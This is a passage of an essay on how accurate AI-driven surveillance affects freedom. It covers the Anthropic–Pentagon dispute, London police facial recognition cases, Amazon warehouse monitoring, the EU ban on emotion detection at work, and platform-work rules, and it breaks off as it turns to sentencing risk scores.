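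The government may not need to collect the data itself. US law lets it buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, as Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), notes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He warns that AI can assemble this scattered, individually innocuous data into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life. This is Solove's aggregation on the scale of a whole population. Buying the data also means that companies share in the power it gives. In *Freedom, Silent Power and the Role of an Historian*, an interview with Skinner, Biały suggests that the "silent power" that comes from data no longer belongs only to political institutions.

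### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

Amodei issued the statement during a dispute with the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The department's terms of use had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

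On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused two days later.

Amodei gave different reasons for the two restrictions. He accepts that fully autonomous weapons may be critical to national defence, but says current AI is not reliable enough to power them. Better engineering could overcome that objection. He calls mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, an objection that would still hold if the model made no mistakes. Anthropic also worried about errors in surveillance, and told the department that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

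The department denied wanting to do either of these things. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, its spokesman Sean Parnell said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department had no interest in using AI for it. Whether that is reassuring depends on what counts as mass surveillance. If buying people's location records is legal, an official could claim that it is also legal to use AI to build a profile of every American from them.

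On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk, and barred military contractors from doing business with it. The department designated the company under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In April, judges in Washington refused to suspend one of the designations while the case continued. In their order, reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), they identified Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses as the impetus for that designation.

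The courts have since reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it due process. She found no evidence that the company could access, alter or shut down a model after the department deployed it. Her ruling left the department free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

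On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and took seriously the danger that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the dissenting judge thought the law covered suppliers who might sabotage or manipulate a product, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms.

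On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in late November that the court probably would, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing that month. According to Constantin, the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by September.

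These cases concern how the government may treat a supplier, not whether it may use AI to watch Americans. Anthropic's refusal also gave the public little of the protection that republicans want. It was a contract term that the company had no technical means of enforcing and could have given up in negotiation, as it gave up others. The department also went to another supplier.

Hegseth objected that unelected technology executives were trying to gain a veto over military operations. His objection has some merit, since Americans do not control Anthropic any more than they control the NSA. But if every lawful use is allowed, people have only the protection the law provides, and the government can legally buy their records without a warrant. Congress could require a warrant for such purchases and let the people affected challenge them in court. Those rules would apply to the department whichever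 company supplied its AI.

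## Live facial recognition in London

The Metropolitan Police, London's main police force, is much more open about scanning faces than the NSA was about collecting phone records. It announces most deployments in advance, puts up signs near the cameras and publishes the results. Those results show very few known errors, so it is easy to imagine the same system with none.

### How the cameras work

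Officers load a watchlist of photographs of people they are looking for, then usually park a van with cameras in a busy street for a few hours. The judgment in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) describes what happens next. Software measures the facial features in each photograph and expresses them as a set of numbers called a biometric template. It does the same for every face that comes close enough to the camera, compares the new template with each one on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score. A score above the threshold, 0.64 since July 2024, triggers an alert. Trained officers then compare the two images and decide whether to approach the person. Under the force's policy, an alert alone does not justify an arrest.

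If there is no alert, the software deletes the passer-by's template immediately and blurs their face on the officers' screen. The force deletes the footage within 31 days and the watchlist within 24 hours.

The threshold has to be strict because the software compares each passer-by with everyone on the watchlist, and a longer list gives each passer-by more chances to resemble somebody on it. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory tested the system at a threshold of 0.6. The system wrongly flagged about 1 passer-by in 60,000 with 1,000 people on the watchlist, and about 1 in 6,000 with 10,000 people on it. Both results work out at about one false alert per 60 million comparisons.

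Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but makes the software miss more people on the list. Nobody knows how many it misses, because it deletes the template of anyone it fails to match.

### What zero errors would change

The Metropolitan Police's annual report covers September 2024 to September 2025. The 2026 figures are totals across the individual deployments listed in the force's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026).

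| | September 2024 to September 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 3,147,436 | About 4.0 million |
| Alerts | 2,077 | 2,372 |
| False alerts | 10 | 13 |
| Arrests | 962 | 1,230 |
| Scans per arrest | About 3,270 | About 3,250 |

In the first period, removing every error would have spared ten people a false alert. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), officers did not stop four of them, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested nobody because of a false alert. The cameras would still have scanned more than 3.1 million faces, counting some people more than once. A perfect system would also have caught the wanted people whom the real one missed, so the same number of scans would have led to more arrests.

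The system already produces no known false alerts in most deployments (228 of 240 in the first eight months of 2026). Three of these were at Oxford Circus, where the cameras scanned about 131,000 faces and the police made ten arrests, or one for every 13,000 scans. Three deployments in Brixton, also without a known false alert, led to 43 arrests from about 109,000 scans. The system scanned about five times as many faces for each arrest at Oxford Circus as it did in Brixton.

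Eight of the ten people falsely flagged in the first period were Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Even if half of all the people scanned had been Black, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten only about 5% of the time. But the software may not be the cause, because a false alert requires a similar face on the watchlist. A list with many Black people on it could produce more false alerts for Black passers-by even if the software were equally accurate for everyone. The National Physical Laboratory found no statistically significant differences in error rates by race or gender. Ten cases are too few to establish the cause, though a system without false alerts would end the dispute.

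Perfect accuracy would not change where the police put the cameras. Of the 240 deployments, 25 were on North End, a shopping street in Croydon in south London, while Richmond station had one. Someone who works in a shop on North End could have been in range on 25 days. London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026) raises the concern that the technology disproportionately affects Black and brown communities. If the cameras go mainly to areas where those communities live, their members will be scanned more often, however accurate the software is. The police could even out the exposure by sending more vans to Richmond, but they would then be scanning more people.

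### What the police gain

The case for the cameras is strong. More than a quarter of the 962 arrests involved violence against women and girls, including suspected rape, strangulation and domestic abuse. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, officers arrested a man wanted by the courts for nearly ten years for harassing a woman. By April 2026, the cameras had led to a total of more than 2,100 arrests, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*. Officers might eventually have found some of these people by other means, but potential victims would have stayed at risk until then.

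The cameras may also spare innocent people from being stopped. An officer with only a description of a suspect may stop many people who fit it. In one year, officers using the cameras made 962 arrests and briefly questioned six people after false alerts.

From October 2025 to March 2026 the force tried fixed cameras in Croydon. IET's *Facial recognition pilot in south London leads to 100 arrests* reports that the police mounted them on lamp posts and other street furniture at both ends of North End, monitored them remotely, and switched them on only when officers were nearby. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) attributes 173 arrests to the trial. The police reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year, and offences linked to violence against women and girls by 21%. Without figures for a similar area that had no cameras,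 it is hard to know how much of the fall the cameras caused.

The Metropolitan Police also report that 85% of Londoners support using the technology to keep them safe, though people who support occasional camera vans might feel differently about permanent cameras on every high street. The government's public consultation found both strong support for police use of the cameras and a demand for stronger safeguards.

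Some of the people the cameras correctly identify are not wanted for arrest. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2025) objected that this was true of most people flagged. Some are on the watchlist because a court has restricted what they may do. In Lewisham, for example, an alert led officers to a registered sex offender whose court order banned him from hiding his internet history. They found him using a private browsing app, and he is now serving 20 months in prison. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, the police stopped 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaches.

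The other 79 were also correct matches, so better software would not have prevented those stops. It seems reasonable for people under such orders to expect some checks. But checking whether people obey a court order is a broader purpose than finding fugitives, and accuracy doesn't show how far the police should extend that purpose.

### Why South Wales Police lost

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, brought the first major British challenge to the technology. He said that South Wales Police cameras had scanned him in a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition the following March. A police officer reviewed 290 alerts from that period and found that 208 of them, or 72%, were false, compared with 0.5% in London in 2024–25. But Bridges was not complaining about a false alert. The police never stopped him, and the software would have discarded his data almost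 immediately.

Bridges won on appeal in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). The Court of Appeal held that the force's rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. The list could include "persons where intelligence is required", which in effect meant anybody who interested the police. A senior officer usually chose the location, but the rules set no limits on that choice.

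The judges also found that the force had breached its equality duty, because it had never checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer would not reveal its training data, for commercial reasons. The officer who reviewed the alerts saw no bias, but he could not compare error rates between groups because the software had deleted the data of people who passed without triggering an alert. The judges considered this safeguard crucial to privacy. For London, the National Physical Laboratory avoided this conflict between fairness and privacy by testing the software separately on footage from earlier deployments.

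Bridges lost on one important point, his claim that the scanning was disproportionate, meaning that its benefits did not justify the intrusion. He argued that the court should count the intrusion on everyone who passed the cameras. The judges thought the effect on him was negligible and did not become weightier because other people experienced it too. "It is not a question of simple multiplication", they wrote. They added that a court might need to consider everyone affected when someone challenges a general policy rather than two particular deployments.

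This is a sensible way to think about small individual harms, since a million people who each wait one second longer at a traffic light have not suffered anything comparable to one person's ten days in jail. The republican objection, however, concerns the power that a network of cameras gives the police, and does not depend on adding up small harms. That power could be large even if no single scan affects anyone much.

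### Why the Metropolitan Police won

Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo challenged the use of live facial recognition in London in a case the High Court decided in April 2026. Perfect accuracy would have resolved Thompson's complaint but not Carlo's.

In February 2024 the system matched Thompson, a Black community worker, to a photograph of his brother. A court had issued a warrant for the brother, who was accused of inflicting grievous bodily harm on Thompson. Officers doubted they had the right man but still questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. The police later paid him a settlement.

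Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, stayed away from a demonstration at the King's coronation because the police had announced they would use facial recognition there, and she avoids the Notting Hill Carnival for the same reason. No camera had misidentified her. Her account shows how a chilling effect can work, though not how many people feel it. She also described an officer who tried to stop a passer-by for covering their face. He told her that this was legal but suspicious. The judges excluded that statement because it concerned how officers applied the policy, not whether the policy was lawful.

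The force had replaced its policy in September 2024, after the case began. The new policy allows the cameras in hotspots for crime or missing people, at certain public events and important infrastructure, and in places where specific intelligence suggests a particular person will be. The police find crime hotspots by dividing London into hexagons 400 metres across. A hexagon qualifies if its crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising there, is in the top quarter for its policing area. Because this standard is relative, about a quarter of the hexagons in each area would still qualify if crime halved everywhere.

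The two sides disagreed about how much of London the policy covered. Professor Martin Utley, who did calculations for the claimants, put it at 62%, counting only roads and including the approaches to hotspots. The police said that the parts of hotspots where they could physically place cameras made up 7.6% of London. Holgate and Farbey thought neither figure mattered, because a policy can cover most of a city and still limit officers with clear rules.

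The claimants also argued that the policy did not sufficiently connect the people on the watchlist with the place where the police were looking. The judges found such a connection for some categories of people, but the police accepted that there was none for others, such as suspects in serious crimes and people wanted by the courts. The published figures suggest that much of the list is the same everywhere. On 23 June 2026 the police used a list of 18,083 people at Earl's Court in west London and one of 18,102 at Bethnal Green in the east.

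The judges nevertheless upheld the policy. In their view, a power is arbitrary if officials can use it on a "whim", out of malice, or for a purpose other than the one it was granted for. Under the new policy, an officer must apply in writing, and an authorising officer must decide whether the deployment is proportionate. Commanders then supervise the deployment and can stop it. The judges thought this process was very different from leaving the decision to one officer's hunch.

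The judges did not decide whether the benefits of live facial recognition justified scanning millions of people, because Thompson and Carlo accepted that the police could lawfully use it in some circumstances and did not argue that its use was disproportionate. The judges heard only a brief argument about racial discrimination, and declined to consider permanent cameras such as those in Croydon because that would be speculation. William Page, a legal academic writing on the law blog Inforrm, criticises the challenge as too narrow and reports that Thompson intends to appeal.

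### Rules that the police can rewrite

The court's test shares an ideal with republicanism. Holgate and Farbey quote an earlier judgment that invokes John Adams's phrase "a government of laws and not of men". But republicans also want the people subject to the laws to control whoever makes them. In this case, the police themselves wrote the policy that makes up a large part of the relevant "law".

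The policy protects Londoners from a rogue officer better than it protects them from the force as a whole. The force defines a hotspot and chooses the threshold, its own officers authorise each deployment, and the board that oversees the technology answers to the force's management. If the force decided to allow cameras in the top half of hexagons instead of the top quarter, an officer who sent a van to a newly eligible street would be following a clear published rule, so the court's test would probably give people there little protection. When the claimants' expert evidence raised the issue of the permitted area's size, the judges said that the choice between the top quarter and the top tenth was not a matter of arbitrariness.

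For republicans, then, internal rules and senior authorisation are not enough. But the force also faces outside checks. Human rights and data protection law apply to it, the Information Commissioner can enforce the data rules, and courts can rule against it. Bridges, for example, contested a police force's use of facial recognition in court and had it declared unlawful, although no officer had ever stopped him.

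Still, a court in this kind of case decides only whether a policy is lawful, not whether it is wise, and only after someone challenges a particular use. These limits are sensible because judges should not make policing policy or guess about the future. So someone else, such as Parliament, has to decide before the police install the equipment how much power they should have.

### Why accuracy makes tracking easier

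In 2026 the police have typically run one or two deployments a day, for a few hours each, in a city of about nine million people. Big Brother Watch's claim that the cameras risk making London feel like an "open prison" therefore overstates what they do now. The scans leave no lasting template of anyone who does not match, though they may still count as observation. But accuracy would make a larger network more useful in at least two ways.

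One way accuracy lets police scan many more people is by saving officers' time. Of the 2,372 alerts in the first eight months of 2026, 13 were false. If the ratio of false to correct alerts had been the same as in South Wales, officers would have had to deal with about 6,000 false alerts.

More accurate cameras also make it easier to follow one person. Suppose the police put a journalist on the watchlist, and she passes ten permanent cameras on her way to meet a source. If each camera has an independent 70% chance of recognising her, the chance that they record her whole route is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. That rises to 35% if each camera has a 90% chance of recognising her, to 90% if each has a 99% chance, and to 100% if the cameras are perfect.

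Deletion would not protect the journalist, because it applies only to people who are not on the list. The current policy would, since it does not let the police add someone merely for being a journalist. But she would then depend on the policy and the people who enforce it, and every improvement in the software would make a breach of the policy more damaging. If the police had only a few vans, they would have to build most of the network before they could follow her across London, whereas with permanent cameras throughout the city they would only need to add her photograph to the list.

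### The planned statute and watchdog

On 4 November 2026 the government proposed outside checks on police use of facial recognition. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) sets out plans for a statute covering facial recognition and similar technologies, and for an independent body to monitor compliance and enforce standards. The government would require independent testing for bias by age, gender and race, and would write a code of practice in consultation with the new body. In extreme cases, the body could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force using the technology.

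This would be a considerable improvement on republican grounds, because the Metropolitan Police could not repeal the statute and the watchdog would not need the force's permission to go to court. Much depends on details the government has not settled. If the Home Secretary could dismiss the watchdog's head at will, the watchdog would be independent of the police but not of the government, which has just spent £11 million to triple the number of facial recognition vans in England and Wales. It also matters whether someone like Carlo could make the watchdog investigate a complaint, and whether it could object to lawful but excessive uses or only to breaches of the rules.

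The proposed limit on where the police may use the cameras looks weak. According to the Home Office, officers would have to believe that wanted people "could be present in an area". With some 18,000 people on the watchlist, wanted people could be present on most busy streets in London. In the first eight months of 2026, 238 of the 240 deployments produced at least one alert. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal gave an example of a stricter standard, which would require the police to have reasonable grounds to think that people on the list will be there. Parliament could adopt that standard, or require a link between the place and each person on the list.

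Parliament could also use the statute to allow many more cameras. The government says it wants the new framework to support the adoption of emerging surveillance technologies as well as provide safeguards. If the public and an effective watchdog controlled a larger network, republicans might consider it less dominating than today's vans. Someone who does not want the police to scan her face on the way to work would have more to complain about, and she would have to base her objection on privacy.

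## Tracking and emotion detection at work

Workers in Amazon's French warehouses carry handheld scanners that track them for most of the shift. The scanners show them what to store, pick or pack next, and record the time of each scan. On 23 January 2024 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, announced a €32 million fine against Amazon France Logistique, which runs these warehouses. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) describes the system as excessively intrusive. The regulator did not accuse Amazon of recording false times or of tracking some groups of workers more closely than others.

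### Timing every scan

Amazon used the scans to calculate statistics about each worker, and the CNIL ruled that three of these statistics were unlawful. "Stow Machine Gun" reported an error when a worker stored an item less than 1.25 seconds after scanning the previous one, because Amazon had found that people who worked that fast were likely to misplace items or cause a safety risk. "Idle time" recorded any period of ten minutes or more without a scan. "Latency" recorded gaps of one to ten minutes around breaks and at the start and end of shifts.

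Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR* describes how managers used these figures. Idle periods appeared as blue bars on a supervisor's dashboard. Amazon said they usually meant that the equipment had failed, the worker needed help with the task, or she was taking an unauthorised break. If a worker built up too much idle time, or her weekly performance fell by more than 10%, the company sent her an "awareness letter", which sometimes led to disciplinary action. Amazon said it needed the latency figures because supervisors could not check in person whether thousands of people were at their stations. In 2019, the year of the CNIL's inspections, Amazon's French warehouses had 6,200 permanent workers and 21,000 temporary ones.

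The CNIL ruled that it was illegal for Amazon to measure work interruptions "with such accuracy". It objected to the level of detail in the readings, not to their correctness, and only for certain purposes. It accepted that Amazon needed to monitor the handling of goods precisely for quality and safety. But it said employees could not reasonably expect their employer to follow them to the nearest second, and that they might have to justify even a very short pause. It also thought Amazon could manage with less data, because supervisors could use live data to see who needed help, and weekly totals to judge performance and plan training.

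The CNIL also considered the scanners' precision when it set the fine. It found that they tracked work so completely and continuously that they differed in scale from traditional monitoring and kept workers under constant pressure.

More accurate software would make some of these harms worse. If the scanner could identify exactly why each worker had stopped, a woman whose equipment had failed would no longer need to explain herself, which would be a real gain. But her supervisor would also know when she had gone to the toilet, how long she had stayed there and whether she had stopped on the way back to talk to a union representative.

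### What the appeal changed

Amazon appealed, and on 23 December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, cut the fine to €15 million. It ruled all three indicators lawful. According to ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026), the court found that the indicators went no further than Amazon's legitimate interests required and did not excessively infringe workers' rights to privacy or to healthy and safe working conditions. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* gives the court's reasons for each indicator.

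| Indicator | The CNIL's objection in 2023 | The court's answer in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stow Machine Gun (under 1.25 seconds between items) | It follows storage work to the nearest second | It detects possible errors in one kind of task and sets no required speed |
| Idle time (ten minutes or more) | Workers may have to justify any interruption | It ignores short pauses and does not govern legally required breaks |
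| Latency (one to ten minutes) | Workers may have to justify even very short interruptions | It applies only just before and after scheduled breaks |

The court upheld the CNIL's objection to keeping every indicator for 31 days. Amazon had not shown why it needed such detailed records for that long to reassign, train or evaluate people. A worker who scanned an item every ten seconds for seven hours a day would generate about 55,000 timestamps over 22 working days. Weekly totals would show that she was slow one week without letting a manager search her records for a particular afternoon.

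So the law now restricts what data Amazon may keep much more than what it may measure. This protects workers from having their past searched, but does little for those who feel under pressure during a shift. During the CNIL's proceedings, Amazon said it would stop using Stow Machine Gun, raise the threshold for recording inactivity to 30 minutes and keep data for only seven days. The ruling appears to leave it free to reverse the first two changes. In republican terms, workers benefit from the higher threshold because the company has chosen to be lenient. They are still better protected than the kind master's slave, because a regulator that Amazon does not control can inspect its warehouses and fine it.

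### If emotion detection worked

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) gives examples of such systems from the European Commission's draft guidelines, such as using webcams and voice recognition to see whether call centre staff are angry, or inferring emotions from the way someone types.

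The European Commission's *Recital 44*, an introductory passage of the Act, gives two reasons for the ban. The first is that the science is weak. People express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and the same person may not always express them in the same way, so the systems are unreliable and may discriminate. The second is that the technology is intrusive and employers and schools have power over the people they would use it on, a combination that could lead to unfavourable treatment of individuals or whole groups.

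A perfect emotion detector would remove the scientific objection and any discrimination caused by misreading people. But it would be more intrusive and give the employer more power. An employee who privately despises her manager can now be polite and keep her job. If software correctly reported her contempt, the manager could pass her over for promotion and give another reason.

A perfect emotion detector would also change what an employer can demand. In *The Managed Heart* (1983), a study of flight attendants, the sociologist Arlie Hochschild distinguished surface acting, in which workers display a feeling they do not have, from deep acting, in which they try to produce the feeling itself. A call centre can currently judge only whether its staff sound cheerful, but with a perfect detector it could require them to feel cheerful. It could then discipline a worker for feeling sad the day after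 a funeral, even if she had been pleasant to every customer. Because people have far less control over their feelings than over their behaviour, she might be unable to comply however hard she tried.

The scope of the ban also suggests that power was the more important reason. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the ban stops a shop from using an emotion detection system on its employees, but not on its customers. The science is no better for customers, but they can usually shop elsewhere, while an employee depends on the shop for her wages. The Future of Privacy Forum likewise identifies the imbalance of power as the main reason for the ban.

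Other limits are harder to explain this way. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, meaning data about people's bodies or physical behaviour, such as faces, voices or movements. According to the guidelines, it does not cover inferring emotions from written text. That limit makes some sense if the worry is that software misreads faces, but little if the worry is employers' power over workers, because an employer could learn just as much about who is unhappy by running a language model over everyone's messages.

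The narrow safety exception covers protecting life and health but not property, and under the guidelines an employer cannot use it to monitor stress or burnout in general. Pain and fatigue do not count as emotions, so the ban does not cover a system that warns when a lorry driver is falling asleep. Even if a detector could perfectly identify employees close to burnout, a company could not use it for general welfare checks. Some people might therefore miss out on help they need, though others would hide their distress from a doctor if they thought their manager might find out.

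In some cases, the guidelines respond to the imbalance of power by controlling who sees the results instead of banning the technology. HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that call centres may use these tools for personal training if they do not share the data with human resources staff. This seems sensible, provided workers can trust that the data will not be shared. If managers could see the results, a rule against using them would be hard to enforce, because nobody could easily prove that a manager had acted on them. The case for a ban is therefore strongest where the employer has access to the results.

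The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The ban on emotion detection at work remains in force, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. However, the amendment postpones the rules for "high-risk" systems from August 2026 to December 2027. These include systems used in employment decisions, such as software that ranks applicants or evaluates staff.

### Measuring pressure

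*A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) combined 94 samples with a total of 23,461 people. It found that monitoring increased workers' stress whatever form it took, with no evidence that it improved performance. Workers had more positive attitudes when employers were open about the monitoring and made it less invasive, but these choices did not remove the stress.

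The effects of monitoring are small on average. In a separate meta-analysis of 70 samples, Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) found that monitoring had a correlation of 0.11 with stress, −0.10 with job satisfaction and −0.01 with performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. If half of a workforce were monitored and half were highly stressed, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that about 55 in 100 monitored workers were highly stressed, compared with about 45 in 100 of the others. Averages like these combine very different kinds of monitoring, from checkout systems to cameras pointed at workers' faces, and can hide programmes that work. For example, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) studied 392 restaurants that installed software to detect theft by staff, and found that theft fell and productivity rose.

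Whether a person or a program does the watching may also matter. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments. In one, 157 participants invented ideas for a theme park while either a research assistant or a supposed AI system monitored them over a video call. After a few minutes, the monitor told them they were not producing enough ideas and should try harder. Participants who thought an AI was monitoring them came up with fewer ideas, and more than 30% of them criticised the surveillance, compared with about 7% of those monitored by a person. In another experiment, with 117 people, those monitored by the supposed AI again performed worse and felt they had less autonomy.

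In the largest experiment, 814 people imagined working in a call centre. Those monitored by an algorithm felt less autonomous and were more inclined to resist, for example by leaving. Both effects were weaker when the company said it used the algorithm to help employees develop rather than to evaluate them. This is consistent with the guidelines, which allow emotion detection in personal training, but a company could say its monitoring is for development and then use it to decide whom to dismiss.

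People do not always prefer a human observer. *Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) found that people accepted behaviour tracking more readily when only technology was involved, because they worried less about being judged. They could still prefer a human observer in other cases if what they object to is being judged. A worker can get information about her own work from software without facing another person's opinion, but when the software criticises her work, she is judged and has no one to argue with.

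None of these studies tested a perfect system. Participants in the theme park experiment may have resented the AI because they doubted that it could recognise a good idea. If so, evidence of its accuracy would have reassured some of them. But the supposed AI and the research assistant gave the same criticism, so the difference in reactions did not come from the software making more mistakes. The experiments lasted minutes and put nobody's job at risk, so they are better evidence that algorithmic monitoring can make people feel controlled than of how much harm it does over a working life.

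### Managing by app

Ride-hailing drivers and food couriers often have no human supervisor. An app offers them jobs, sets or calculates their pay, records customers' ratings and can lock them out. Researchers call this algorithmic management. In *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy* (2022), the political theorists James Muldoon and Paul Raekstad argue that some of these systems allow a company's owners and managers to dominate its workers. On this account, the domination comes from those people rather than from the algorithm, which makes it practical for them to direct thousands of workers they never meet.

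Measuring workers correctly does not give them any say over what the company measures or rewards. A courier's app might record every delivery accurately, apply the same pay formula to everyone and lock out only people who have broken the company's rules. The company could still change the formula overnight, or decide that refusing three jobs in an evening is now against the rules. Because the courier does not know how refusing a badly paid delivery across town will affect her next month, she has reason to accept it, even if the company never penalises anybody for refusing.

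The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *Freedom at Work: Understanding, Alienation, and the AI-Driven Workplace* (2022) that explanations have value in themselves, as well as practical uses such as finding errors or learning how to get a better result. Work takes up a large part of most people's lives, and to decide what attitude to take towards it, they need to understand how their workplace is organised and what purpose their own role serves. Someone who understands this can endorse the arrangement, put up with it for the money or try to change it. If opaque software organises the work, a worker can follow every instruction and still be unable to take a considered view of what she is doing. Vredenburgh calls this a form of alienation.

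This complaint would also apply to the perfect app, since its instructions could be correct and still make no sense to the courier. A right to an explanation of a particular decision would not be enough to resolve it, because knowing why she lost one job would not show her how the whole system works.

One problem with Vredenburgh's argument is that work was often baffling before anyone used AI. A clerk in a large insurance company may never have known why head office wanted a form filled in three times. Vredenburgh can reply that those workplaces were defective too, but then the complaint is about opacity in general, and software is only one cause of it. Some people also don't want to understand their work and would rather be paid more. The argument seems strongest when a company could easily explain the system and chooses not to. If workers understand a system's purpose and main rules, the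 argument gives less reason to abandon it just because nobody can fully explain it. A courier could also understand how the app works and still have no power to change it.

### Consent and the freedom to quit

The obvious reply to both complaints is that nobody forces people to take these jobs. A worker who accepts a scanner or an app in return for wages has consented to it, and unlike the slave, she can leave if she comes to dislike it. Some people may reasonably prefer a closely monitored job that pays better, or app work that lets them choose their hours. If a law banned the monitoring and the company then hired fewer people, some of the workers the law was meant to protect would be worse off.

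This reply is strongest when workers can easily leave. The political theorist Robert Taylor argues in *Exit Left* (2017) that republicans should take competition seriously because an employer has little power over staff who can easily go elsewhere. But the more a worker would lose by leaving, the more power her employer keeps. If she would lose three months' wages while looking for another job, her employer can impose anything she would rather bear than that loss. Changing jobs also does not help much if every warehouse in the area uses the same scanners. European data protection authorities generally doubt that employees freely consent to monitoring, because refusing may have consequences.

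Monitoring can also protect workers. A system that detects a driver's eyes closing may save the driver and others on the road, and making it less accurate would help no one. This is why Recital 44 makes an exception for safety. A worker could hardly object to an alarm in the cab that kept no record. She might object if the company kept recordings and used them to count her yawns for reasons unrelated to safety, but the guidelines prohibit this by requiring that data collected under the exception be used only for safety.

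Tracking software can also protect workers from unfair treatment by the human supervisors it replaces. A manager can give the best shifts to friends, punish women for long breaks but overlook men's, or invent a complaint about someone he dislikes. A correct record makes all this harder, and a worker accused of slacking could use it to prove that she was at her station. For people who have worked under a manager like this, that protection may matter more than the discomfort of being measured. But they may still face arbitrary power, because the company decides what to record, who can see it and which figures lead to dismissal. Like the rules for police cameras in London, the software restrains the individual official more than the organisation. A worker with her own access to the records would get most of the protection against bias without the company keeping a second-by-second history of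 everyone else.

### The Platform Work Directive

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the 2024 Platform Work Directive into national law. It applies to companies that organise people's work through digital platforms, so it covers the courier but would not normally cover an Amazon warehouse. It makes it easier for people whom a platform controls to claim employee status, because the platform must prove that they are not employees. Most of its rules on algorithms also protect genuinely self-employed people.

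The directive forbids platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process any personal data about a worker's emotional or psychological state. Unlike the AI Act's ban, this one covers more than biometric data, so a platform could not avoid it by analysing a courier's messages instead of her voice. Platforms also may not process private conversations, collect data while someone is not offering or doing work, or use data to predict whether people will exercise rights such as joining a union. These prohibitions apply even if the software is accurate. A correct prediction that a courier is about to organise her colleagues is more dangerous to her than a wrong one, because the company can act before she does.

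Platforms must tell workers which automated systems they use and the main factors behind the decisions, which addresses part of Vredenburgh's complaint. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. The worker can ask for a written explanation and a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. At least every two years, the platform must involve workers' representatives in evaluating the effects of its systems. It also may not use these systems in ways that put undue pressure on employed platform workers, a rule that could apply even to a pay formula that worked exactly as designed.

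These rules let workers contest more than errors, but the platform keeps much of its power. It reviews its own decisions, and it can uphold a harsh one if it breaches nobody's rights. It must inform and consult workers' representatives but doesn't need their agreement. For example, if the platform wants to lower the pay for long deliveries, it may have to explain the change to the couriers and hear their objections. Their ability to stop it will depend on their contracts, national employment law and how many of them will refuse the work together.

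## Risk scores in criminal sentencing

Defendants who object to a court's use of risk scores cannot choose a different court. In Wisconsin, a judge sent Eric Loomis to prison after reading a report that included a computer-generated score for his risk of reoffending. Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing because the judge had considered the score.

### What Loomis objected to

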